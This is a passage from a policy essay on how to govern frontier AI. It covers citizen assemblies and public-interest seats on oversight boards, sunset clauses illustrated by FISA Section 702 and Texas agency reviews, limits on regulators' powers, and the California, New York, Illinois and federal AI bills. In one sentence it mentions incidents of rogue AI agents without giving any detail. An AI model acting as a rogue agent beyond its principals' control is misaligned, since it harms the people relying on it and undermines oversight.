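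Businesses cited the fewest sources. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than the companies they represent, so businesses may be leaving the formal arguments to them.

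Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, 5 per cent of the total, produced 55 per cent of the self-citations. They included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

These findings support giving universities and civil society groups a place on the body, since they supply evidence that companies leave out. The findings don't show that this evidence was good or that agencies acted on it. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, so it provides little evidence about ordinary citizens. Businesses may not need to cite evidence in their comments when they can lobby officials directly, and they know things about their own models that no university could cite.

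Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court. A token seat similarly lets an institution point to the public's presence without having to change anything. Kris Rose, who has worked on governance for technology companies, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that organisers of early attempts to gather public views on AI treated them as a pleasant extra and kept them apart from the main decisions. One test of a public seat is whether anyone can name a decision that its holder changed.

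### Choosing citizens by lot

A board made up of representatives from organised groups leaves out everyone who doesn't belong to one. Sortition, the selection of members by lottery, can include them. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a group that broadly resembles the population, have it hear from experts, and ask it for proposals that a large majority can support. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes the method, cites an OECD count of almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021.

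New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a recent citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, on how the local government should use AI. Forty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends and put in more than 1,000 hours between them. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, which suggests that they were doing more than endorsing a prepared list.

A lottery is hard to capture in advance. If 1 per cent of adults belonged to a movement that wanted to control AI, a random panel of 40 would have about a one in three chance of including any of them. But enthusiasts are more likely to accept the invitation, so organisers have to correct for that. People can also influence the panel through the agenda and the choice of expert witnesses. If an AI company or a safety group chose all the experts, selecting the panel by lottery would do little to prevent capture.

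Choosing members by lottery also suits some decisions better than others. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for setting norms and for reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately, but not for technical diagnosis or emergencies. A panel of citizens could help decide how much risk is acceptable and return a year later to judge whether the regulator had kept to that limit, but it should not have to decide overnight whether a model can design a virus.

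Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* goes further by proposing that a randomly selected council choose a few "model constitutions", documents setting out how an AI model should behave. Developers would have to adopt one to get federal contracts. The council's forty members would then have considerable power over a valuable market, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence what they heard. But after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, some developers might prefer such a council to a single official who could change a contract's terms for political reasons.

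The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects to relying so heavily on random selection and deliberation, because a healthy democracy depends on lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after its last meeting and nobody can vote it out, while a union or a consumer group can still complain the following year if the regulator breaks its promises. Researchers have used experiments to study a separate question, whether other people accept a decision more readily because a citizens' panel made it.

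Mackenzie Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) applies the demand for public representation to the events of autumn 2026. In late September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended, and the next morning he revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies. Austin proposes that any structure for governing AI should at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and calls on the companies to honour their stated commitment to democratic governance. Austin also criticises the three labs' planned Standards Authority for having no government supervisor.

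Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. The poll is a good argument for having standards, but it doesn't show who should represent the public in writing them. A "representative" could be someone chosen by lottery, an elected politician, or a group with a large membership, and these choices would produce very different boards.

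### Groups that speak for the public

Organised groups often claim to speak for the public when they represent a small part of it. A safety group might quote that 86 per cent in support of a rule that most of those people had never heard of, and a business group could do the same with a poll about jobs. The power-grab charge gets worse when an institution's founders decide which groups count as the public. If an AI safety institution gave its three public-interest seats to groups with the same donors, a critic such as Sacks could reasonably count them as three votes for the movement.

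Founders could reduce this problem by letting someone else fill the seats. In Ayres and Braithwaite's plan, either the state or a council of public-interest groups chooses the group, which then elects its own representative. An AI board could require the three groups to have no major funder in common, publish their accounts, and compete for their places every few years. Founders who wanted to pack the board would dislike these conditions, so accepting them would be fairly good evidence of sincerity. One seat could also go to a citizen chosen by lot, though a single layman among eight professionals might easily become another token.

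### When nobody can agree

The more evenly a board balances opposing interests, the more often it may deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes to act. Congress chose this design to stop either party from using election law against the other, and it does make that difficult. But it also produces frequent ties, so possible violations can go unpunished.

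Deadlock is more dangerous with AI, because a company may release a model while the board is still arguing. One solution is to set a deadline and say in advance what happens when it passes. On the nine-seat board, the three scientists could recommend whether to stop a release, and their recommendation would take effect after 14 days unless five of the nine members voted against it. The companies would need two more votes to release a model the scientists judged dangerous, and the public-interest groups would need two more to stop one the scientists judged harmless. But this would give the scientists most of the power whenever the others disagreed, and everyone would fight over who appointed them.

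## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When legislators grant the power, they choose the date and usually order a review shortly before it. To keep the power, its supporters have to persuade the legislature again.

Suppose Congress creates a permanent agency that can block AI models, and a few years later most members of both houses want to close it. The president controls the agency and wants to keep it, so he vetoes the repeal, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him. If the agency's powers had been set to expire after five years, a majority in either house could have ended them by refusing to renew them. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes a debate on import duties in the First Congress, in which Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could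 block a repeal. His warning matters more since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because Congress has fewer other ways to restrain an agency that the president controls.

### What can expire

| Type | What happens if legislators do nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring law | The legal power ends, but the agency that used it may survive | Officials may look for another legal basis |
| Expiring agency | The organisation closes | Its duties may pass to another agency or to nobody |
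| Mandatory review without expiry | Nothing changes | Legislators can ignore the review |
| Capability threshold | The power starts or stops when AI models reach a measured level | Whoever measures the level controls the power |

One bill in the Texas Legislature required a review of a state investigations office but provided that the office would not close just because nobody had voted to continue it. This protects a useful body from closing by accident, but it also removes most of the pressure on legislators to read the review.

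A capability threshold ties a regulator's power to the level of danger rather than to a date. For example, the power to block releases might begin once tests show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. But models seldom become less capable, so the power may never end unless the law also names a condition for ending it, such as reliable screening of every order for synthetic DNA. The testers would also decide whether the regulator had any power, which is another reason to protect them from politicians and companies.

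### The case for temporary laws

Alexander Hamilton gave an early argument for expiry dates when he defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for at most two years at a time. He argued that legislators would have to hold a regular public vote on keeping the army, and that each debate would give the opposition a chance to warn the public of any abuse.

Gersen argues that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about a new risk and may be reacting to a frightening event. A temporary law lets them act at once and correct their mistakes when they know more. His main example is American legislation after the attacks of September 2001. AI seems to fit his argument well, since the evidence changes within months.

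Gersen is less sure about Hamilton's reasoning. If a law clearly harms the public, a later legislature might well repeal it anyway. Legislators may also pass a temporary law more easily than a permanent one, and then examine it less carefully when they renew it. Someone who could never win permanent power over AI might therefore ask for five years of it and rely on legislators to renew it out of habit.

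Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is much more critical. She argues that expiry dates damage the political process and lack the benefits their supporters claim, and she doubts that they give legislators better information or more flexibility. She is right that a date doesn't produce evidence, so an AI law would also have to specify who collects the evidence and publishes it before the renewal vote.

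Her worry about the political process is harder to address. Gersen accepts that well-organised interests can use a renewal to lobby for favours, and that legislators can use it to extract favours from those interests. A senator who controlled the renewal of an AI agency could expect heavy lobbying from AI companies every five years.

### The independent counsel

The American independent counsel law is probably the best example of an expiry date ending a power that people had come to see as abusive. Congress passed it in 1978, after Watergate. Credible accusations against a senior official could require the attorney general to ask a panel of three judges to appoint an outside prosecutor, whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, which it did twice in the 1980s.

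Republicans turned against the independent counsel law during Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. The law lapsed in December 1992. Democrats revived it in 1994, and President Clinton signed the bill. Kenneth Starr then investigated Clinton under the law, and many Democrats came to dislike it as much as Republicans had. Starr himself advised the Senate against renewing it, and it expired for good in June 1999.

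The expiry date let Congress drop the law without anyone having to lead a repeal campaign. But this took 21 years and happened only after each party had been a target. If an AI agency mistreated only companies that one party disliked, that party might keep voting to renew it.

### Surveillance powers

Congress has been much more willing to renew surveillance powers. Several provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made most of them permanent in March 2006. A legislature can therefore remove an expiry date at the first renewal, after the date has helped to get the law passed.

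Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, kept an expiry date for longer. It let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. These included messages exchanged with Americans, which the FBI could search without a warrant. Every renewal set a new expiry date, and Congress generally used renewals to change the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

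These changes may have restrained the FBI. In 2024 Congress wrote into law the bureau's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The procedures predate the law, so the expiry date can't explain the whole drop, but the prospect of losing Section 702 gave the FBI a good reason to follow the rules.

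Section 702 lapsed for the first time on 12 June 2026. Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist, was to be acting head of national intelligence, and President Trump tied his own support to an unrelated election bill, as ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026) describes. These immediate reasons had little to do with how well Section 702 worked. Congress still had not restored it by 4 December. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms. Wyden and his allies have long wanted a warrant requirement, and he said he had never felt so close to real reform.

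Collection continued anyway, because a court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, shortly before the law's original expiry date in April, and existing orders stay valid until they run out. The agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the power officially ended. After that, they will generally need a separate court order for each target under a permanent part of the same statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

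The research service also describes a letter that two Republican senators sent just before the lapse, asking the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If an AI regulator's power expired, that power could likewise reappear in a less accountable form. Officials and companies might go back to making decisions in private conversations.

### A cybersecurity law that keeps lapsing

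The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about computer attacks with each other or the government. It had bipartisan support and was set to expire after ten years. It lapsed for six weeks from 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and again for a few days from 31 January 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that the latest short extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs out on 11 December 2026.

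Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment may have merit, but it has little to do with sharing information about computer attacks. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the law to 2035, but even this strong business support has not settled the matter.

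The lapses seem to have done less damage than many feared. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) had warned that companies might become less willing to share. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange this information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to plan.

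This experience is relevant to Amodei's request for government support when AI companies coordinate on safety. If the companies' protection from antitrust law kept expiring, cautious lawyers might tell them to stop talking. A six-week gap in a regulator's power to block models could be more serious, because a developer could release a dangerous open model in that time and nobody could recall the copies.

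### Texas and its agencies

Texas sets an expiry date for most of its agencies, usually about 12 years ahead, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, as the Sunset Commission's *Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017) explains. Before that date, the commission examines the agency and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it.

The Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Legislators abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7 per cent of the number of reviews. They abolished another 54 but transferred their work or merged them with other bodies. In 2025, for example, they let the Texas Lottery Commission close and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

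The commission's influence comes mostly from changing agencies that survive. It reports that 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. Some of these reduced regulation, such as one that abolished licences for guard dog trainers. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have learned to use the process to expand government. Because a bill must pass to keep an agency open, lobbyists have an obvious opportunity to add provisions to it.

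Outside studies give sunset laws limited support. Quandt's *The economic effects of sunset laws*, which summarizes research with T. Jones, finds that expiry dates for agencies are associated with more consistent gains than expiry dates for rules, although the gains vary widely between states. He thinks the dates become "symbolic deadlines" unless the threat of expiry is credible. The association doesn't prove that the dates caused the gains, and Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that helps a legislature reduce the executive's influence over agencies. Gerry hoped for roughly this effect, which would address a fear of presidential power better than a fear of companies.

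### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

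The bill's expiry date covers only the programme, not the duty to take part or the ban on releasing a model without doing so. If the programme closed, developers could no longer take part, so someone could argue that every release above the threshold had become illegal, although a court would probably decide that the ban had lapsed too. The bill also has no rule about returning or deleting model weights, so the government might keep these, the programme's most sensitive information, after losing the power to demand them.

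Critics of the bill could also doubt that the programme would end after seven years, because within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an individual's blog, calls the programme "a de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow. That prediction is too confident, since Congress could ignore the plan. But if Congress did create a permanent regulator in the second year, the programme's expiry date would not limit that regulator.

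The bill has a better safeguard against expansion. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the definition would take effect only after Congress passed a resolution approving it. The bill's reach can still grow without a vote, because more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

The word "sunset" also appears in Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 federal AI bill, but in a different sense. The contents list published by her office includes a "Sunset Section 230 Act", which would repeal the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. That part of the bill would not limit how long an AI regulator keeps its powers.

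### Surviving the renewals

Suppose an AI safety institution needs renewal every five years and has an 85 per cent chance each time. Its chance of surviving four renewals is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 52 per cent. The result is sensitive to the chance of each renewal:

| Chance of each renewal | Survives one | Survives two | Survives four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 85% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
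| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% |

Judging by the Texas totals, 85 per cent is a reasonable guess for the chance of surviving each review. If we count every abolition, including the transfers, about 84 per cent of reviews left the agency or programme in place. If we count only outright abolitions, the figure is 93 per cent, which would give a 75 per cent chance of surviving four reviews. These comparisons are rough, and the calculation assumes that each renewal is independent of the last, although an institution that had survived twice would probably have gained allies who could help it survive again.

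A roughly even chance of closing within 20 years might reassure someone who fears a permanent bureaucracy. It should be less reassuring to someone who fears abuse, unless abuse makes renewal less likely. If legislators renew a well-run institution 95 per cent of the time and an abusive one 50 per cent of the time, the well-run institution has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving two renewals and the abusive one has a 25 per cent chance. If they renew both 85 per cent of the time, the abusive institution is no more likely to close than the well-run one. The independent counsel law eventually lost support because of how prosecutors had used it, but the cybersecurity law lapsed for reasons unrelated to its performance.

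Five years is also a long time in AI. An official could do a great deal of harm before the first renewal, and a company that couldn't afford to comply with the rules might have closed by then. A shorter period would help, but it would also give the institution more chances to lapse. If it had an 85 per cent chance of being renewed every two years, it would have only about a 20 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals.

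Safety could suffer even if the power were eventually renewed. Good testers might leave as the expiry date approached, and a developer facing a difficult test might delay its release until the power had expired. A sunset clause also changes who has to compromise. A company that wants to repeal a permanent rule must persuade both houses and usually the president, but it may be able to block a renewal with a single determined committee chairman or 41 of the 100 senators, enough to prevent a vote under the Senate's usual rules. It could demand a weaker test in exchange for its support. An incumbent could instead ask for a stricter test that its rivals couldn't afford.

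Renewal also lets start-ups that didn't exist when Congress wrote the law explain how the rules have hurt them. Congress might not listen, though, since the largest companies would have had five years to prepare.

### Permanent duties and expiring powers

One way to reduce these risks is to make the weaker duties permanent and let only the coercive powers expire. A law could permanently require the largest developers to report serious incidents and submit their models for testing, but let the power to block a release expire after five years. If Congress did not renew that power, the testers could still warn the public, and Congress would still have the evidence it needed to restore the power. Similarly, the end of Section 702 leaves a slower and more restricted form of surveillance available.

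The Hawley and Blumenthal bill sets an expiry date for the testers' programme but not for the ban on release. It would be easy to redraft the bill so that the ban expired first.

This arrangement is a good answer to people who fear a politician with power over AI, because the power most open to abuse ends by default. It does much less for people who fear rules that protect incumbents. In the earlier example, $30 million of testing for each model drove a start-up out of the market, and a permanent duty to test would make that cost permanent. Congress could exempt small developers, pay for the tests with a levy on the largest ones, or require a review of the duties every few years, with the testing body staying open if legislators missed the deadline.

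The sunset clause would also need rules for orders still in force when the power expires. If every order ended with the power, a developer could release a blocked model the next day. If existing orders continued for a year, officials could issue a batch of new ones just before the deadline, and critics would reasonably feel cheated. A sensible compromise would let orders more than 60 days old continue for up to six months, subject to appeal, and let newer ones lapse unless a court extended them. The expiry date should fall well away from elections and government funding deadlines, so that legislators have fewer unrelated demands to attach to the renewal.

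## Limits on powers

An AI regulator whose powers expire after five years can still do a lot of damage before then, but the law that creates it can also restrict how it uses them. The usual limits are a short list of harms it may address, a size threshold that exempts small developers, deadlines for decisions, written reasons for them, appeal to a court, and a ban on controlling speech or prices. Each makes some kind of abuse harder, though officials or companies can find ways around all of them.

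### A short list of harms

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, focuses on catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law defines this as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. An agency limited to harms on that scale would have little excuse to interfere with a chatbot's politics.

However, legislators can lengthen the list. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, was mainly about frontier models, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also covered disclosure of layoffs caused by AI and a study of content moderation. When the sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, they kept only the core provisions on frontier oversight, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

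Officials can also apply a list of harms too broadly without amending it, because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster. A law that names the harm but no probability would let them block a model over a one-in-a-million risk. A safer law would require evidence that the model makes the harm substantially more likely than it already is with existing tools.

A short list also leaves out harms that build up gradually. If a product injured 30 people in each of 40 separate incidents, it would hurt 1,200 people without any incident reaching California's threshold of 50. Other laws would have to deal with that product.

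### Which developers to cover

A size threshold is meant to keep safety rules from shutting newcomers out of the market. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the objection that such a threshold would go out of date, covering ordinary models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous.

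Suppose a training run of 10^26 calculations costs $100 million today, and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same run would cost $25 million. If a law's threshold were based only on the number of calculations, it would then cover start-ups that could not afford such a run today. Adding a requirement that the run cost more than $100 million would exempt those start-ups, but it would also exempt models as powerful as the ones that first worried legislators.

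Other laws base their thresholds on the company instead. ArcaMax reports that the June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold protects start-ups better than a limit on computing, but it would exempt a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers. A large company might also avoid the duties by moving risky work into a subsidiary, unless the law counts affiliated companies together, as California's does.

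The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Someone has to update the definition, and an agency that can do so alone controls how many companies it regulates. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill addresses this by requiring Congress to approve any new definition.

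Thresholds don't always reassure the companies they are meant to. IBM and Meta objected that New York's frontier AI bill would burden small developers, although its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million on training (PYMNTS). IBM and Meta are both large, so their concern for small developers deserves some scepticism.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

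An official can punish a company by delaying its application instead of refusing it. A deadline after which applications are automatically approved prevents this. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days and may then go ahead, unless the competition authorities ask for more information, which extends the wait.

If requesting information extends the deadline for a review, an AI regulator could delay a company it disliked by sending new questions just before the deadline. The law could allow only one extension, of fixed length. But a regulator running out of time might then refuse approval by default, so it should have to give evidence for a refusal.

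Deadlines are also dangerous if the regulator lacks staff. If a regulator has two testing teams, each needing three weeks per model, and five developers submit models on the same day, the teams can finish only two within 30 days, and the other three go on sale untested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that an approval requirement has real force only if the testing agency can keep pace with every release. It adds that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

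An AI regulator should have to finish its written reasons before its order takes effect, which makes it harder to invent an excuse afterwards. The Pentagon's late memorandum on Anthropic shows why the timing matters. The reasons should have to name the test, the result and the criterion the model failed. Officials can still evade this requirement by using standard phrases or by putting everything important in a classified appendix. A judge with security clearance could read the appendix, but the company would find it hard to answer evidence it had never seen.

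An appeal is much less useful if it is slow. If a model is commercially useful for nine months and an appeal takes a year, the developer can win after the model has lost its commercial value. It will probably prefer to negotiate with the regulator in private, on whatever terms it can get. But if the court suspends the regulator's order during the appeal, the developer could publish an open model that nobody can recall. A reasonable compromise is to leave the order in force and require the court to decide within a few weeks.

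Usually only the developer has a strong reason to appeal. This may make a cautious official too lenient, because he can avoid lawsuits by approving models. Letting a public-interest group challenge an approval, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for other regulators, would reduce this bias but cause more delay.

### Speech and prices

Hemingway and other conservatives fear that a safety agency would become a censor, a worry older than the 2026 dispute. Inserra (2024) made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. A law could forbid an AI regulator to consider the viewpoints in a model's output. The ban should be limited to viewpoints, because a ban on regulating any output would also cover instructions for making a pathogen and prevent the agency from doing its main job.

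A ban on setting prices only partly addresses Stigler's worry that regulators help companies overcharge, because a regulator can raise prices without setting them. For example, if it allows only two companies to sell their best models to the public, those two can charge more.

Officials can easily evade both prohibitions in private. An official might hint that a test will go more smoothly if a chatbot stops mocking the president, which leaves no order for anyone to appeal. Companies need a right to sue over such threats, and employees who report them need protection.

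### California's first attempt

State AI legislation gives some idea of what happens when legislators reduce a safety body's powers. In early 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. It would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to receive developers' yearly certifications, issue guidance and advise the attorney general.

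The division could not have blocked a model on its own, but critics saw it as the start of a new bureaucracy with power over the industry. In August 2024 legislators removed it and gave some of its work to an existing agency and a nine-member board. They also dropped the threat of perjury charges for false certifications and limited the state's ability to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes.

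The changes won over few of the bill's opponents. The Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi came out against it the day after the amendments were announced, and OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm also opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), he objected that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. He also complained that the bill's threshold, which was meant to protect small developers, limited it to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

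SB 1047 failed even after the division was removed, but this may not tell us much about whether limiting an institution's powers reduces opposition. Companies had stronger reasons to object to the precautions and lawsuits that remained in the bill.

### Disclosure in three states

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. It protects whistleblowers and makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to get permission to release a model. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later regulation without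 freezing the technology.

The weakness of this approach is that a company can publish a bad plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer could announce that it does almost nothing about a risk it considers unimportant, or drop a promise by publishing a new policy.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and the final law is much closer to California's.

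Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds compulsory independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on what has happened, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. The law stops cities from making their own rules on AI. That protects developers from dozens of conflicting local laws but leaves a city with no remedy if the state does its job badly.

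John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute usually favours free markets, so his approval suggests that a modest law can win over people who would oppose a licensing agency.

### Did weaker powers quiet the critics?

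David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture 15 days after Newsom signed SB 53, even though the law is based on disclosure. Weak powers therefore do not seem to be enough to prevent the charge.

The episode is still limited evidence. Sacks was only one critic, and he was complaining about state regulation generally, so a different version of SB 53 might not have affected what he wrote. The governor signed SB 53 but had not signed SB 1047. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, later endorsed the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

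Industry support creates a new problem, though, because a rule that companies can accept looks like one they wanted. In June 2026 the libertarian magazine Reason ran an article headlined *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!*

Critics could also say that disclosure was only the beginning. Illinois added audits within a year. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that in November 2026 California published recommendations for baseline safety standards set by the state. There were good reasons to want more after a summer full of incidents involving rogue AI agents. But someone who had accepted SB 53 because it was limited could fairly ask how long the limit would last. Weaker powers seem to have helped with moderate opponents but done very little with determined ones.

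### Three federal bills

The FRONTIER Act began as the June draft, which would have had government-licensed private auditors inspect large developers and set fines of $1 million per violation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry group that feared the audits would expose trade secrets. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this override made it harmful on balance.

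The July bill let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment and overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that viewed the bill favorably. By December, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, had revised it so that stronger state laws would remain in force.

Two more bills had joined it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. The table also includes Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October.

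| Proposal | Who tests models | What a developer must meet | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The government | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | The government | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary | Stronger ones survive |
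| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No federal safety standards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Laws on frontier AI are overridden |

The three bills in Congress would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, where the president can control it, so their other limits on its power matter a great deal.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval for every advanced model, so an official could hold one back by doing nothing. Of the three bills, it most needs a deadline. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Replacing private pressure with a written procedure could reduce the risk of abuse, provided the procedure includes firm criteria.

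Binding safety standards restrict the regulator as well as the company. The FRONTIER Act looks milder because it has none, but if the government can block a dangerous model and no rule defines how dangerous is too dangerous, officials have more room to treat two similar models differently.

The SAFE AI Act draft would give the regulator the widest powers. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to banning fully automated research. An official could greatly favour one company by setting a lower limit on capability growth for its rival. Requiring the same limit for every developer at the same level of capability would help, though officials might still disagree about which developers were at the same level.

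According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would combine strong oversight with due process and limit its emergency power to cases of "serious and immediate danger". That power would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. The delay gives officials time to consult people and write careful standards, but for a year and a half the secretary could stop models before those standards existed. The bill could make early emergency orders lapse after, say, 21 days unless a court confirmed them.

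### Anthropic's draft

A law can also protect companies from abuse so thoroughly that the regulator becomes useless. Many AI safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, came close to this. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would limit government action to imminent and catastrophic risks.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to stop a model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy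 group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

Suppose the department thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone kill 20,000 people in the next two years. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but a judge might well say that a 5 per cent chance over two years isn't imminent. The developer could show the judge precisely how much revenue it would lose.

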